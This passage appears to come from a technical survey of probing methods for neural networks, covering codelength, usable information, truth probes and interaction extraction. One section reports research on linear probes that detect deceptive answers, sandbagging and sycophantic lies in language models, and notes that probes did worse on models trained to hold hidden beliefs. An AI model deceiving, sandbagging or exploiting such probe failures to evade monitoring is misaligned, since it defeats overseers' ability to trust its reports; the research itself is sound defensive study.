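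Their online code avoids sending the weights. The two sides agree beforehand on the type of probe, its random starting point and how to train it, and then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, up to 0.2% of the data.
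4. Both retrain on everything sent so far and go on to 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.2%, 6.25%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%.

With $t_i$ for the number of labels sent after block $i$, and $S$ blocks in all, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ stands for the features, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that needs only a few examples to do well makes the later blocks cheap. A probe that gets there only after seeing half the data has paid for its mistakes along the way.

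Voita and Titov had 950,028 words to label with 45 tags. At 5.5 bits per label, a message without any probe would take about 5.2 million bits. With a probe that had two hidden layers, they found the following (codelengths in thousands of bits):

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online codelength, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer with context | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
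| Second layer with context | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity was negative. The codelength was still longer for the random tags, because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. On the first layer with context, the accuracies differed by only 5.6 points, but the codelength for the random tags was more than five times as long. Earlier researchers had to shrink the probe or its training set by hand to bring out such differences. Voita and Titov also tried a code that transmits the probe's weights explicitly, and found the same pattern.

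Codelength and selectivity can still rank layers differently. In these results, the second layer with context has higher selectivity, but the first has a shorter codelength for the real tags. A layer's selectivity is higher when random tags are harder to learn from it, whereas its codelength for the real tags depends only on how quickly the probe learns those tags.

Codelength has two practical advantages over control tasks for the method of Cheng and colleagues. It doesn't require recurring words, so it works for reviews and photographs. It also depends on the probe's probabilities, as do the log-odds used to compute an interaction, whereas accuracy depends only on the predicted label.

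### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define ease of extraction by limiting who does the extracting. Their example is an intercepted military message in code. In the sense of information theory it reveals a great deal about the enemy's plans, but it is of no use to anyone who cannot break the code. They therefore choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define

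$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z)$ is the lowest average loss any member of the family can reach without the features, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid h)$ is the lowest with them. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the first term is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits, the layer holds 0.7 bits of linearly usable information. When the family contains every possible function, the definition gives ordinary mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues set out to estimate.

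Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow with processing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text increases its usable information. So a layer can't add information about the label, but it can make more of that information linearly usable, as the falling error of Alain and Bengio's probes shows.

Another version, for single examples, compares the probability of the correct label with and without the features. In a balanced task with two labels, a probability of 0.9 for the correct label corresponds to 0.85 bits, and a probability of 0.1 corresponds to −2.3 bits. The log-odds that Cheng and colleagues use rise and fall with this quantity, so their score in effect measures the linearly usable information for one input.

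Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, however many examples it would take to find it, while codelength also reflects how hard that predictor is to find. The two measures can give different results on layers with thousands of features, where a good linear classifier may exist but 50,000 training images are too few to find it.

Neither measure has ended the debate. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that probes for language models' capabilities still mostly learn from correct labels, so it remains unclear what the probe has learned for itself. They propose training the language model further with random rewards, which contain no information about the answers, and measuring how much it improves. They also show how little a single accuracy figure can reveal. Two versions of OLMo both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems,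 but after training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Their method changes the network's weights, so it can't replace a probe on a frozen layer.

### Why Cheng and colleagues chose a linear probe

Cheng and colleagues reply to Belinkov's survey in an appendix, where they defend the linear probe as a measure of how far a layer's features can be used directly for classification.

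This is a good answer to Pimentel and colleagues. With a fixed family of linear classifiers, the probe estimates a definite quantity, which is linearly usable information. A more powerful probe would estimate a different quantity. But only the network's last layer uses its input features linearly. In ResNet-20, the third block's features go into the fourth block, which is nonlinear and can use patterns that a linear probe can't. "Directly applicable" therefore means applicable if the network's output had to be computed at that point, as with the logit lens.

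Their reply on baselines is weaker. They say that they don't compare overall performance in the usual way, and they take the strong similarity between adjacent layers' interactions as partial evidence that the method is faithful. The similarity does suggest that the results are more than noise, but it would also appear if neighbouring probes learned the same shortcuts from the same labels. A control with random weights is meant to test for this. They report neither such a control nor the accuracy of their probes, so a reader can't tell how much of an early layer's score comes from training and how much from the image itself. Running the same probes on an untrained ResNet-20 would take little compute.

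### When a probe fails

A layer can contain everything needed to determine the label and still leave a linear probe at chance. Suppose it stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1:

| a | b | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four cases are equally common, a positive weight on $a$ helps when $b$ is 0 and does equal harm when $b$ is 1. The same goes for $b$. The loss is lowest when both weights are zero, so the probe gives every input a probability of 0.5. A straight line can put three of the four cases on the correct side, but minimising the loss does not produce that line. The features hold 1 bit of information about the label, but a linear probe can use none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case,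 in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but low usable information.

The log-odds are also zero for every input, masked or not, so every interaction at this layer is zero. But the next layer may compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1). The first number minus twice the second equals the label, so a linear probe on that layer can be right every time. Comparing the two layers would show the interaction only at the later one, although the earlier layer already contained both a and b.

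A researcher who gets a low score can train a small nonlinear probe on the same features. If it succeeds, the information is present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. If it also fails, the information may be missing, or extracting it may require a larger probe or more examples. Pimentel and colleagues' inequality gives only a lower bound, so a failed probe cannot prove that information is absent. A linear probe can also fail because its training stopped too early or because it received pooled features, even when a better linear probe would succeed on the same layer.

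Cheng and colleagues write that the low layers of two of their networks trained on CIFAR-10 could not learn interactions that "could be directly used for classification". A linear probe can establish no more than this. They also claim that the low layers of BERT and DistilBERT usually could not encode the final output's interactions. The XOR example shows why a linear probe's failure is not enough to support this stronger claim.

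## Whether the probe holds on data it was not trained on

A linear probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a collection of film reviews happens to cover many bad horror films. A probe could learn that "blood" indicates a negative review. It would score well on held-out reviews from the same collection, because they cover the same bad horror films, but it would do worse on reviews from a magazine for horror fans.

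Belinkov describes this as a gap between tasks and datasets. The task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, whatever the film. A dataset is a finite set of labelled examples that represents the task. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy had argued earlier that datasets do this imperfectly. Belinkov also noted that few researchers had studied how the choice of dataset, for the network or the probe, affects the results.

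*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses z for the property a probe is meant to detect and z\* for another property that happens to correlate with it. A probe that predicts z may be detecting only z\*. Its success still shows that the features carry information correlated with z, but this is a weaker result than most researchers want.

A probe can perform much worse on data it was not trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on such data, apparently because they had partly learned to detect a text's language and topic.

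### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes meant to detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true. They rebuilt an earlier experiment by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30b, using seven datasets of short true and false statements about topics such as animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained small nonlinear networks as probes on the features of each statement's last word, using six datasets for training and the seventh for testing, and kept the best of ten probes.

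On the model's last layer, the probes' accuracy ranged from 72.2% for animals and companies to 97.0% for capitals. The capitals figure is inflated because that dataset overlaps heavily with the cities dataset. On scientific facts, the probes scored 82.6%.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. They also tried adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

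| Layer of LLaMA 30b | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

On the last layer, a probe that ignored "not" would get about 17% of the negated facts right, and one that handled it perfectly would get about 83%. The actual accuracy, 40.8%, is between the two but below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets. One candidate is whether the words of a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "not". If a researcher computed interactions from a probe that ignored "not", every interaction involving that word would be zero, even at a layer that represents negation well.

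Later results are more favourable. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, and that probes transferred better on larger models. On LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on statements comparing the size of two numbers were over 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations. The same paper tested whether such probes merely detect likely text. Probes trained on likelihood did well on the translations, where likelihood and truth are strongly correlated (r = 0.95), but did worse than chance on datasets where the two are opposed. *Truth is universal* reports a classifier with 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

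Transfer to negation also depends on the layer. Researchers often measure transfer by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards gets 0. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, but those in the middle layers transferred well.

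The layer at which an interaction appears can depend on the probing dataset, which matters when comparing interactions across layers. With these probes, negation would seem to emerge in the middle of the network, but a probe trained on data that included negated statements might detect it several layers earlier.

### Deception probes on held-out datasets

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell honest from deceptive answers in role-play scenarios. They tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two about insider trading, and 0.606 on the one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

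The layer did contain the information the original probe missed. Probes trained directly on the test datasets reached 0.936 and 0.950 on insider trading and 0.869 on sandbagging. They used only each answer's coordinates along the top 100 principal components, the directions in which the role-play features varied most. The original probe had given weight to directions that worked for role-play but not elsewhere.

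Yoo and Skapars then searched for components that would transfer. Using 8 to 15 of these components, a probe still trained only on role-play improved from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the test datasets, so these figures are an upper bound. When a language model instead chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any test data, the probe reached 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. These results all come from one model and one training dataset.

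*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but not to sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Separately trained probes can therefore disagree even when a single direction would work on all their datasets. So although most pairs of probes for different tasks on Qwen 2.5 7B pointed in nearly unrelated directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), the model may still have a shared representation of truth.

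von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the accidental companions of truth directly. They took eight linear probes from earlier work, which differed mainly in their training data, and built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it: the likelihood of the text, the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or obedience to instructions. In the last of these, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The wrong answer had square brackets and the right one did not.

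Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. It was also linear, so linearity alone does not explain the failures.

### How much training data a probe needs

A few positive examples can be enough to train a probe, and adding many negative examples helps. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared this with training on equal numbers of each. With one to ten spam emails, using 1,750 negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best kinds of probe. With one to ten dishonest answers, using 340 negatives raised it by 0.055. The advantage almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

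These gains were measured on new examples from the same dataset. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 for the smallest training sets and lowered it by 0.011 for the larger ones. Doubling the number of positives with synthetic examples from a language model helped, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to learn the language model's writing style.

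Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared how much training data probes need to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained the probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and tested them on 14 held-out datasets. Reaching half of the possible improvement took a median of 22 examples each for high stakes and harm, and 164 for instructions.

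Instruction-following was hardly more difficult to learn within one kind of conversation. If the training examples were of the same kind as the test set, 7 to 11 were enough for half of the improvement, whichever property the probe had to detect. The difference came from transfer between kinds:

| Property | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic | AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
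| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe for high stakes can be trained on one kind of example and work nearly as well on the others, but a probe for instructions needs many kinds in its training set, and more examples of one kind are a poor substitute. Nobody seems to have measured how much variety a sentiment probe needs. A researcher could test this by sorting reviews into plain, negated and sarcastic ones, training a probe on one group and testing it on the others.

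Probes can also keep working after the network changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, in four model families, probes trained on one model to detect harmful requests had a similar AUROC on two of its successors, although further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35°. But the probes' decision thresholds did not transfer from one dataset to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that lie detectors, including two kinds of probe, worked better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lie, but the probes did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

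### Checks on new data

The most useful check is to hold out whole datasets, as Levinstein and Herrmann did, because a random split leaves the same accidental patterns in the training and test data. The held-out dataset also has to be really new, and their capitals dataset was not.

A second check is to vary the wording while keeping the label, or to change the label with as few words as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on pairs that differed only in whether the system prompt called the assistant honest or deceptive. They withheld that prompt's features from the probe because those features would have revealed the label. For sycophancy, 29% of the negative examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right, so a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify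 them.

Results on several datasets should be reported separately, because an average can hide the differences between them. The three AUROC values of Yoo and Skapars average 0.73, but transfer was good on one insider-trading set and nearly failed on sandbagging.

AUROC is also an imperfect measure for interactions, because it compares the scores of different inputs, while an interaction depends on how the log-odds change between versions of one input. A threshold that fails to transfer may not affect the interaction. If the log-odds of all four versions of "not good" rise by the same amount, the increases cancel and the interaction remains 4.0. But a probe can rank whole reviews well and still respond wrongly to a single word. Pairs of sentences that differ by one word test that response more directly.

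### Training the probe on the network's own data

In their appendix on Belinkov's survey, Cheng and colleagues call the imperfection of the training dataset "a real drawback". They say they mitigate it by training each probe on the same dataset as the network.

Using the same data to fine-tune the network and train the probes removes the mismatch between the two datasets. If Cheng and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and trained the probes on restaurant reviews, a low score at an early layer might only reflect the unfamiliar vocabulary, and the restaurant reviews would add their own accidental regularities. Sharing the data also makes networks easier to compare. Belinkov wanted to see different architectures trained on one dataset, and Cheng and colleagues come close to that, although their language models had been pretrained on other text.

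Held-out reviews from the same dataset share its accidental regularities. If "blood" mostly appears in negative reviews, the network and the probe can both learn to rely on it. If the network does use "blood" this way, an interaction containing the word describes the network correctly, though it reveals little about sentiment in general. But the probe may also pick up the regularity from an early layer when the network's output does not depend on it. Testing on held-out reviews would not expose either case, and only an intervention could show whether the output depends on the word.

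Cheng and colleagues' evidence that interactions generalise has the same weakness. They count an interaction as generalisable if different networks trained for the same task share it, and they found that networks share simple interactions more often than complex ones. But their networks were also trained on the same dataset, so they could have learned the same accidental patterns from it. They also found that simple interactions were more stable when they added slight noise to training examples. But if most aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 appear against a blue sky, slight noise would not remove that pattern, and an interaction that relies on it could still be stable.

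Reusing the network's training data also gives probes on the deepest layers features that separate the classes unusually well, because the network has already learned to classify those examples. A researcher could instead train the probes on half of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and test them on the other half. With 5,000 training images, probes on wide early layers would need pooled features or a penalty on large weights.

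A researcher can look for shared accidents by running the network and its probes on a second collection of reviews. If a probe loses much more accuracy than the network, the probe probably relied on something that matters less to the network's output. If both lose about the same, the network may have learned the same accident as the probe. The researcher can then train new probes on the second collection and recompute the interactions for the original sentences. Interactions that stay the same are less likely to be accidents of either dataset. Cheng and colleagues report no such test. The test would also measure a probe's accuracy only on complete reviews, while 1,023 of the 1,024 scores for a ten-word sentence come from masked versions.

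## Calculating interactions from the probe's score

A researcher turns the 1,024 scores of a ten-word sentence into interaction effects by adding and subtracting them. The full method of Cheng and colleagues also fits two sets of adjustable numbers to the scores, and both sets can change which interactions count as salient.

### The AND formula on three words

Let $v(x_T)$ be the score when the researcher keeps only the variables in the set $T$ and masks the rest. The AND interaction of a group $S$ is

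$$I_{\text{and}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. The sum covers every subset of the group, including the empty set and the group itself. A score gets a plus sign if an even number of the group's variables are missing, and a minus sign if an odd number are.

The phrase "not very good" has eight versions. The scores below are invented and, for readability, given as log-odds of "positive". The correct label is "negative", so Cheng and colleagues would reverse the sign of each score, which would only reverse the sign of every effect.

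| Words kept | Score | Effect of this group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "very" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "good" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "not", "very" | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| "not", "good" | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| "very", "good" | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| all three | −0.6 | −0.3 |

For a single word, the effect is its score minus the score with no words. For "very" and "good" it is

2.8 − 0.2 − 2.0 + 0.0 = 0.6

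and for all three words it is

−0.6 − (−0.4) − (−1.0) − 2.8 + (−0.5) + 0.2 + 2.0 − 0.0 = −0.3

In the pair effects, "not" reverses "good" (−2.5) and "very" strengthens it (0.6). The effect of all three words is harder to interpret. It equals the interaction of "very" and "good" when "not" is always visible, minus their interaction when "not" is masked. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) lists this property among its axioms. With "not" visible, the pair's interaction is −0.6 + 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.3. So "very" strengthens "good" by 0.6 in "very good" but only by 0.3 after "not", and the three-word effect is the difference, −0.3.

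The largest effect is 2.5, so the usual 5% threshold is 0.125. The interaction of "not" and "very" falls below it, and the other six effects are salient.

A more common way to explain a score is to give each word one number for its importance. The best known of these, the Shapley value, divides each interaction equally among its words. Here it gives −1.9 to "not", 0.35 to "very" and 0.95 to "good". These values also add up to −0.6, but they do not show that "good" adds 2.0 by itself and loses most of that to "not".

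### Why the effects always add up

The seven effects of the words sum to −0.6, the score of the whole phrase. The same holds for every masked version: 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.6 gives 2.8, the score of "very good". This is universal matching:

$$v(x_T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I_{\text{and}}(S)$$

The proof takes a few lines. Replace each effect on the right by its formula, and count how often the score of some smaller set $L$ occurs. It occurs once for every group $S$ that contains $L$ and lies within $T$. If $T$ has $k$ more variables than $L$, then $\binom{k}{m}$ of these groups have $m$ more variables than $L$, and in each of them the score has the sign $(-1)^m$. Its total weight is therefore

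$$\sum_{m=0}^{k} (-1)^m \binom{k}{m} = (1-1)^k$$

which is 0 whenever $k$ is at least 1. Only $L = T$ is left, with a weight of 1.

The proof holds for any eight numbers in the score column, even if they don't come from a neural network. The formula turns them into eight effects, and adding the relevant effects recovers each original number.

Every function passes the universal matching test, so passing it is not evidence that interactions describe a network well. Cheng and colleagues write that sparsity and universal matching together "mathematically guarantee the faithfulness" of the explanation, but their argument depends on sparsity, the claim that a few effects are large and the rest are close to zero. Matching is still a reason to choose this formula over others, because Li and Zhang cite a proof that no other definition of the AND effects adds up in this way.

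### OR interactions

Suppose a score is 1 if at least one of two words is present and 0 if neither is. The AND formula needs three effects to describe this simple rule. Each word has an effect of 1, and the pair has an effect of −1, which cancels the double counting when both are present.

An OR interaction describes it with one. For a group $S$ with at least one variable,

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_{N \setminus T})$$

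where $N$ is the set of all variables and $N \setminus T$ is what remains after masking $T$. For the pair, this is −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1, and for each single word it is 0. The formula is the AND formula with the roles of "kept" and "masked" exchanged, apart from the minus sign in front. Its effects also match every score, if one adds up the groups that have at least one visible member.

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give the example of a network that recognises sky from any one of several blue patches. With ten such patches, the AND formula produces 1,023 effects, each 1 or −1, whereas a single OR effect can express the same rule.

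For a single variable, AND and OR mean the same thing, so Cheng and colleagues add the two effects and count them as one.

### Splitting the score between AND and OR

A network could use both kinds of rule, so the method divides each score into two parts:

$$v_{\text{and}}(x_T) = 0.5\, v(x_T) + \gamma_T \qquad v_{\text{or}}(x_T) = 0.5\, v(x_T) - \gamma_T$$

The AND formula applies to the first part and the OR formula to the second. Each masked input has one adjustable number $\gamma_T$, so a ten-word sentence has 1,024 of them. The two parts add up to the score whatever values these numbers take, so universal matching always holds and gives no basis for choosing the values.

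Cheng and colleagues choose the values that minimise the total absolute effect,

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|$$

Minimising the sum of absolute values, which statisticians call the lasso, tends to push many effects to exactly zero. In the two-word example, the absolute values add up to 2 with an even split ($\gamma_T = 0$) and to 1 if the whole score goes to the OR part. No split gives a smaller total, because the effects themselves must add up to 1.

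*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) points out that the split is ambiguous. Its example is a sum of three AND rules and one OR rule on five variables, which can be described by either four effects or six AND effects. Minimisation selects the four-effect description here because its total is 4, compared with 6 for the other.

But it does not always settle the matter. Take only "not" and "good" from the table above, with scores of −0.5 and 2.0 separately and −1.0 together. These are two ways to describe them:

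| Effect | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| "not" by itself | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| "good" by itself | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| "not" AND "good" | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| "not" OR "good" | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Total absolute effect | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both splits reproduce all the scores, and no other split has a total below 5.0. Negation is the strongest effect in the first split, but in the second the AND interaction is only a fifth as strong, and "not" greatly lowers the phrase's score even without "good". The two splits therefore give different answers about how strongly a layer represents the negation.

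Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the random starting values for $\gamma_T$ by extracting interactions twice from each of two BERT models, using the same film-review sentences but different starting values. They then compared the 100 strongest interactions of each kind. For the smaller BERT, the two runs shared 10.9% of the AND interactions and 16.2% of the OR interactions. For the larger one, they shared 17.8% and 20.9%. Ten words form 1,024 possible groups, so two random selections of 100 would share about 10%.

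These figures probably exaggerate the problem for the strongest interactions. If only a few dozen interactions are salient, most of the top 100 are weak, and their ranking could easily change. Still, Chen and colleagues show a sentence for which the five strongest interactions differed between runs.

They attribute the different results to separate local minima with similar totals, but that can't be quite right. The total absolute effect is a convex function of the $\gamma_T$ values, and every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The runs must either have found different solutions with equal totals, like the two splits of "not good", or have stopped before reaching a minimum. Knowing which happened would be useful because longer optimisation would help only if the runs stopped early.

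Their remedy is to extract interactions from several networks at once. For each group of variables, the main penalty applies only to the largest effect among the networks, so once one network has an interaction, the others can have it too with little added penalty. On one sentence, the two BERT models then shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions, compared with 16 under the ordinary method. Some of that increase comes directly from rewarding agreement. Applying the same remedy to the layers of one network would make the layers look more alike, so the result could no longer be used to test whether they are.

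Cheng and colleagues use the ordinary method and do not report their starting values. Li and Zhang say these are usually zero, which makes a result repeatable but still arbitrary where there are ties. A simple precaution is to repeat the extraction from several random starting points and keep only the interactions that recur. Another is to also report the plain AND effects, which are less concise but uniquely determined.

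### The noise term

Higher-order interactions are very sensitive to small errors in the scores, so slight irregularities can look like complex interactions. Chen and colleagues show that if each score contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in an interaction of order $m$ has variance $2^m \sigma^2$, because the formula combines $2^m$ scores. At order 10, the standard deviation of the noise is 32 times that of a single score.

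To counter this, Cheng and colleagues subtract a small learned correction $\delta_T$ from each score before calculating the effects. They limit its size to

$$|\delta_T| < 0.04 \cdot |v(x_N) - v(x_\emptyset)|$$

or 4% of the difference between the score of the complete input and that of the fully masked one. The corrections are learned together with the split, again by minimising the total absolute effect. Universal matching then holds exactly only for the corrected scores. The original scores can differ from them by up to 4% of the range.

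But the formula multiplies the corrections in the same way as the noise. If all of them happen to have the most unfavourable signs, an AND interaction calculated on the whole score can shift by $2^m$ times the limit:

| Order | Scores combined | Largest possible shift, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8% |
| 2 | 4 | 16% |
| 3 | 8 | 32% |
| 4 | 16 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 | 128% |

At order 5, the corrections could in principle create or remove an interaction 1.28 times as large as the entire range. For "not very good", the range is only 0.6, so each correction is at most 0.024. Together, the corrections could still shrink the effect of all three words from −0.3 to about −0.11, which would no longer be salient.

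The worst case is unlikely. If the corrections were random and evenly spread between their limits, the typical shift at order 5 would be about 13% of the range. The optimisation actually chooses corrections that make the total smaller, so it will usually remove effects rather than create them. It can remove the most at high orders, where a real but weak interaction is hard to tell from noise.

Cheng and colleagues set the limit to 3%, 4% and 5% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found almost the same interactions each time. The exact limit therefore matters little within that range, even though the largest possible shift at order 5 grows from 96% to 160%. The test doesn't show the effect of the correction itself, because all three settings allow a substantial correction and they didn't compare these with a limit of zero. Related papers use limits from 2% (Chen and colleagues) to 5% (Li and Zhang),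 so their counts of high-order interactions are not directly comparable.

### What replaces a masked word

All the scores also depend on the baseline values, which differ between papers. Cheng and colleagues used placeholder tokens and average values, while Chen and colleagues set patches of handwritten-digit images to zero. Zhang and colleagues masked photographs by replacing blocks of features in an early layer, and masked parts of three-dimensional objects by moving each part's points to the object's centre.

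None of these truly removes the input. A patch of average colour in a photograph is still input to the network and may affect its output. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite Jain and colleagues (2022), who found that masking can substantially bias a network's predictions, with the masked areas influencing its errors more than the visible ones.

The score of the fully masked input influences more effects than any other score, because it is part of every AND effect. If the input made of three placeholder tokens had a score of 0.5 instead of 0.0, and the other seven scores in the table stayed the same, all seven effects would change by 0.5. The effect of "good" would drop from 2.0 to 1.5, the effect of "very" would change sign from 0.2 to −0.3, and the effect of all three words would go from −0.3 to −0.8.

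Low-order AND interactions are the easiest to interpret, but in long sentences they have a similar weakness because the scores used to calculate them come from the least natural inputs. For two words in a ten-word sentence, the AND formula uses four scores, all from inputs with at least eight masked words. The OR formula for the same pair uses inputs with at least eight visible words.

Jie Ren and colleagues (2023) proposed learning the baseline values instead of fixing them, and used the sparsity of the interactions to define the best values. Cheng and colleagues mention this method as a way to remove the bias but keep fixed baselines in their experiments. Learned baselines might well be less misleading, but they would be a third set of numbers tuned for sparsity, after the split and the noise corrections.

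Using a probe's score adds a problem that the network's own output doesn't have. Cheng and colleagues train each probe only on complete inputs, but masked inputs can produce features unlike any in the training set, and training doesn't restrict how the probe responds to them. Two probes that agree on every complete review can therefore give different interactions for the same sentence.

Accuracy can't be used to check this, because a masked input often has no clear label. If only "good" remains of "not very good", the phrase is positive, but the calculation still uses the log-odds of "negative". A researcher can instead check the fully masked input, which should contain no evidence for either label. If the two labels are equally common, its log-odds should be close to zero, and a value of 3 would mean that the placeholders themselves count as strong evidence. A more thorough remedy is to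 train the probe on masked inputs too, with the network's own output on those inputs as the target.

### The cost of masking every subset

Each additional variable doubles the number of masked inputs:

| Input | Variables | Masked versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-word sentence | 10 | 1,024 |
| Twelve patches of a photograph | 12 | 4,096 |
| Twenty-word sentence | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| All 64 patches of a CIFAR-10 image | 64 | about 18 billion billion |

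For MNIST, Cheng and colleagues therefore choose only ten patches of 3 × 3 pixels from the digit itself. For CIFAR-10, they divide the image into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels and choose 12 at random from the 36 in the centre.

The calculation is practical with so few variables. Chen and colleagues report an average of 45 seconds per film-review sentence for a pair of BERT models, 47 seconds per text for LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and 27 seconds per digit for two image networks. LLaMA is far larger than BERT, yet the first two times are close, which suggests that much of the time goes into learning the split rather than running the network. One run produces the features of every layer, so probing several layers requires no extra runs, but the split and the noise corrections must be learned again for each layer.

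The amount of computation also keeps the samples small. Cheng and colleagues used 100 digits, 30 photographs and 50 sentences. They excluded sentences with unclear words such as stop words, the common words that language software often discards. Many standard lists include "not". If they used such a list, their sentences contain little of the negation that makes sentiment an interesting test.

Choosing a few variables also changes what the interactions mean. Chen and colleagues leave the unchosen variables visible in every version. Cheng and colleagues do not discuss this, but their formula masks only the chosen variables, so even the "fully masked" photograph would show 52 of the 64 patches. The network might still recognise an aeroplane from those.

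A visible background also makes some higher-order interactions look like lower-order ones. When "not" is always visible, the interaction of "very" and "good" is 0.3, the sum of their own effect (0.6) and the effect of all three words (−0.3). The result looks like an interaction of order two, although it includes one of order three. Similarly, an interaction between two patches of a photograph includes every interaction those two have with any of the 52 visible patches. Cheng and colleagues measure complexity by order throughout, and for photographs the order counts only the chosen patches.

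### Evidence for sparsity

If a few interactions reproduce all the scores of an input, they are a real simplification. Ren and colleagues proved that AND interactions are sparse under three conditions:

1. There are no interactions above some order $M$, which is smaller than the number of variables.
2. The average score rises, or at least does not fall, as more variables become visible.
3. The average score does not collapse when variables are masked. With $m'$ variables visible, it must be at least $(m'/m)^p$ times what it is with $m$ visible, for some constant $p$. (Here a score means its difference from the fully masked score.)

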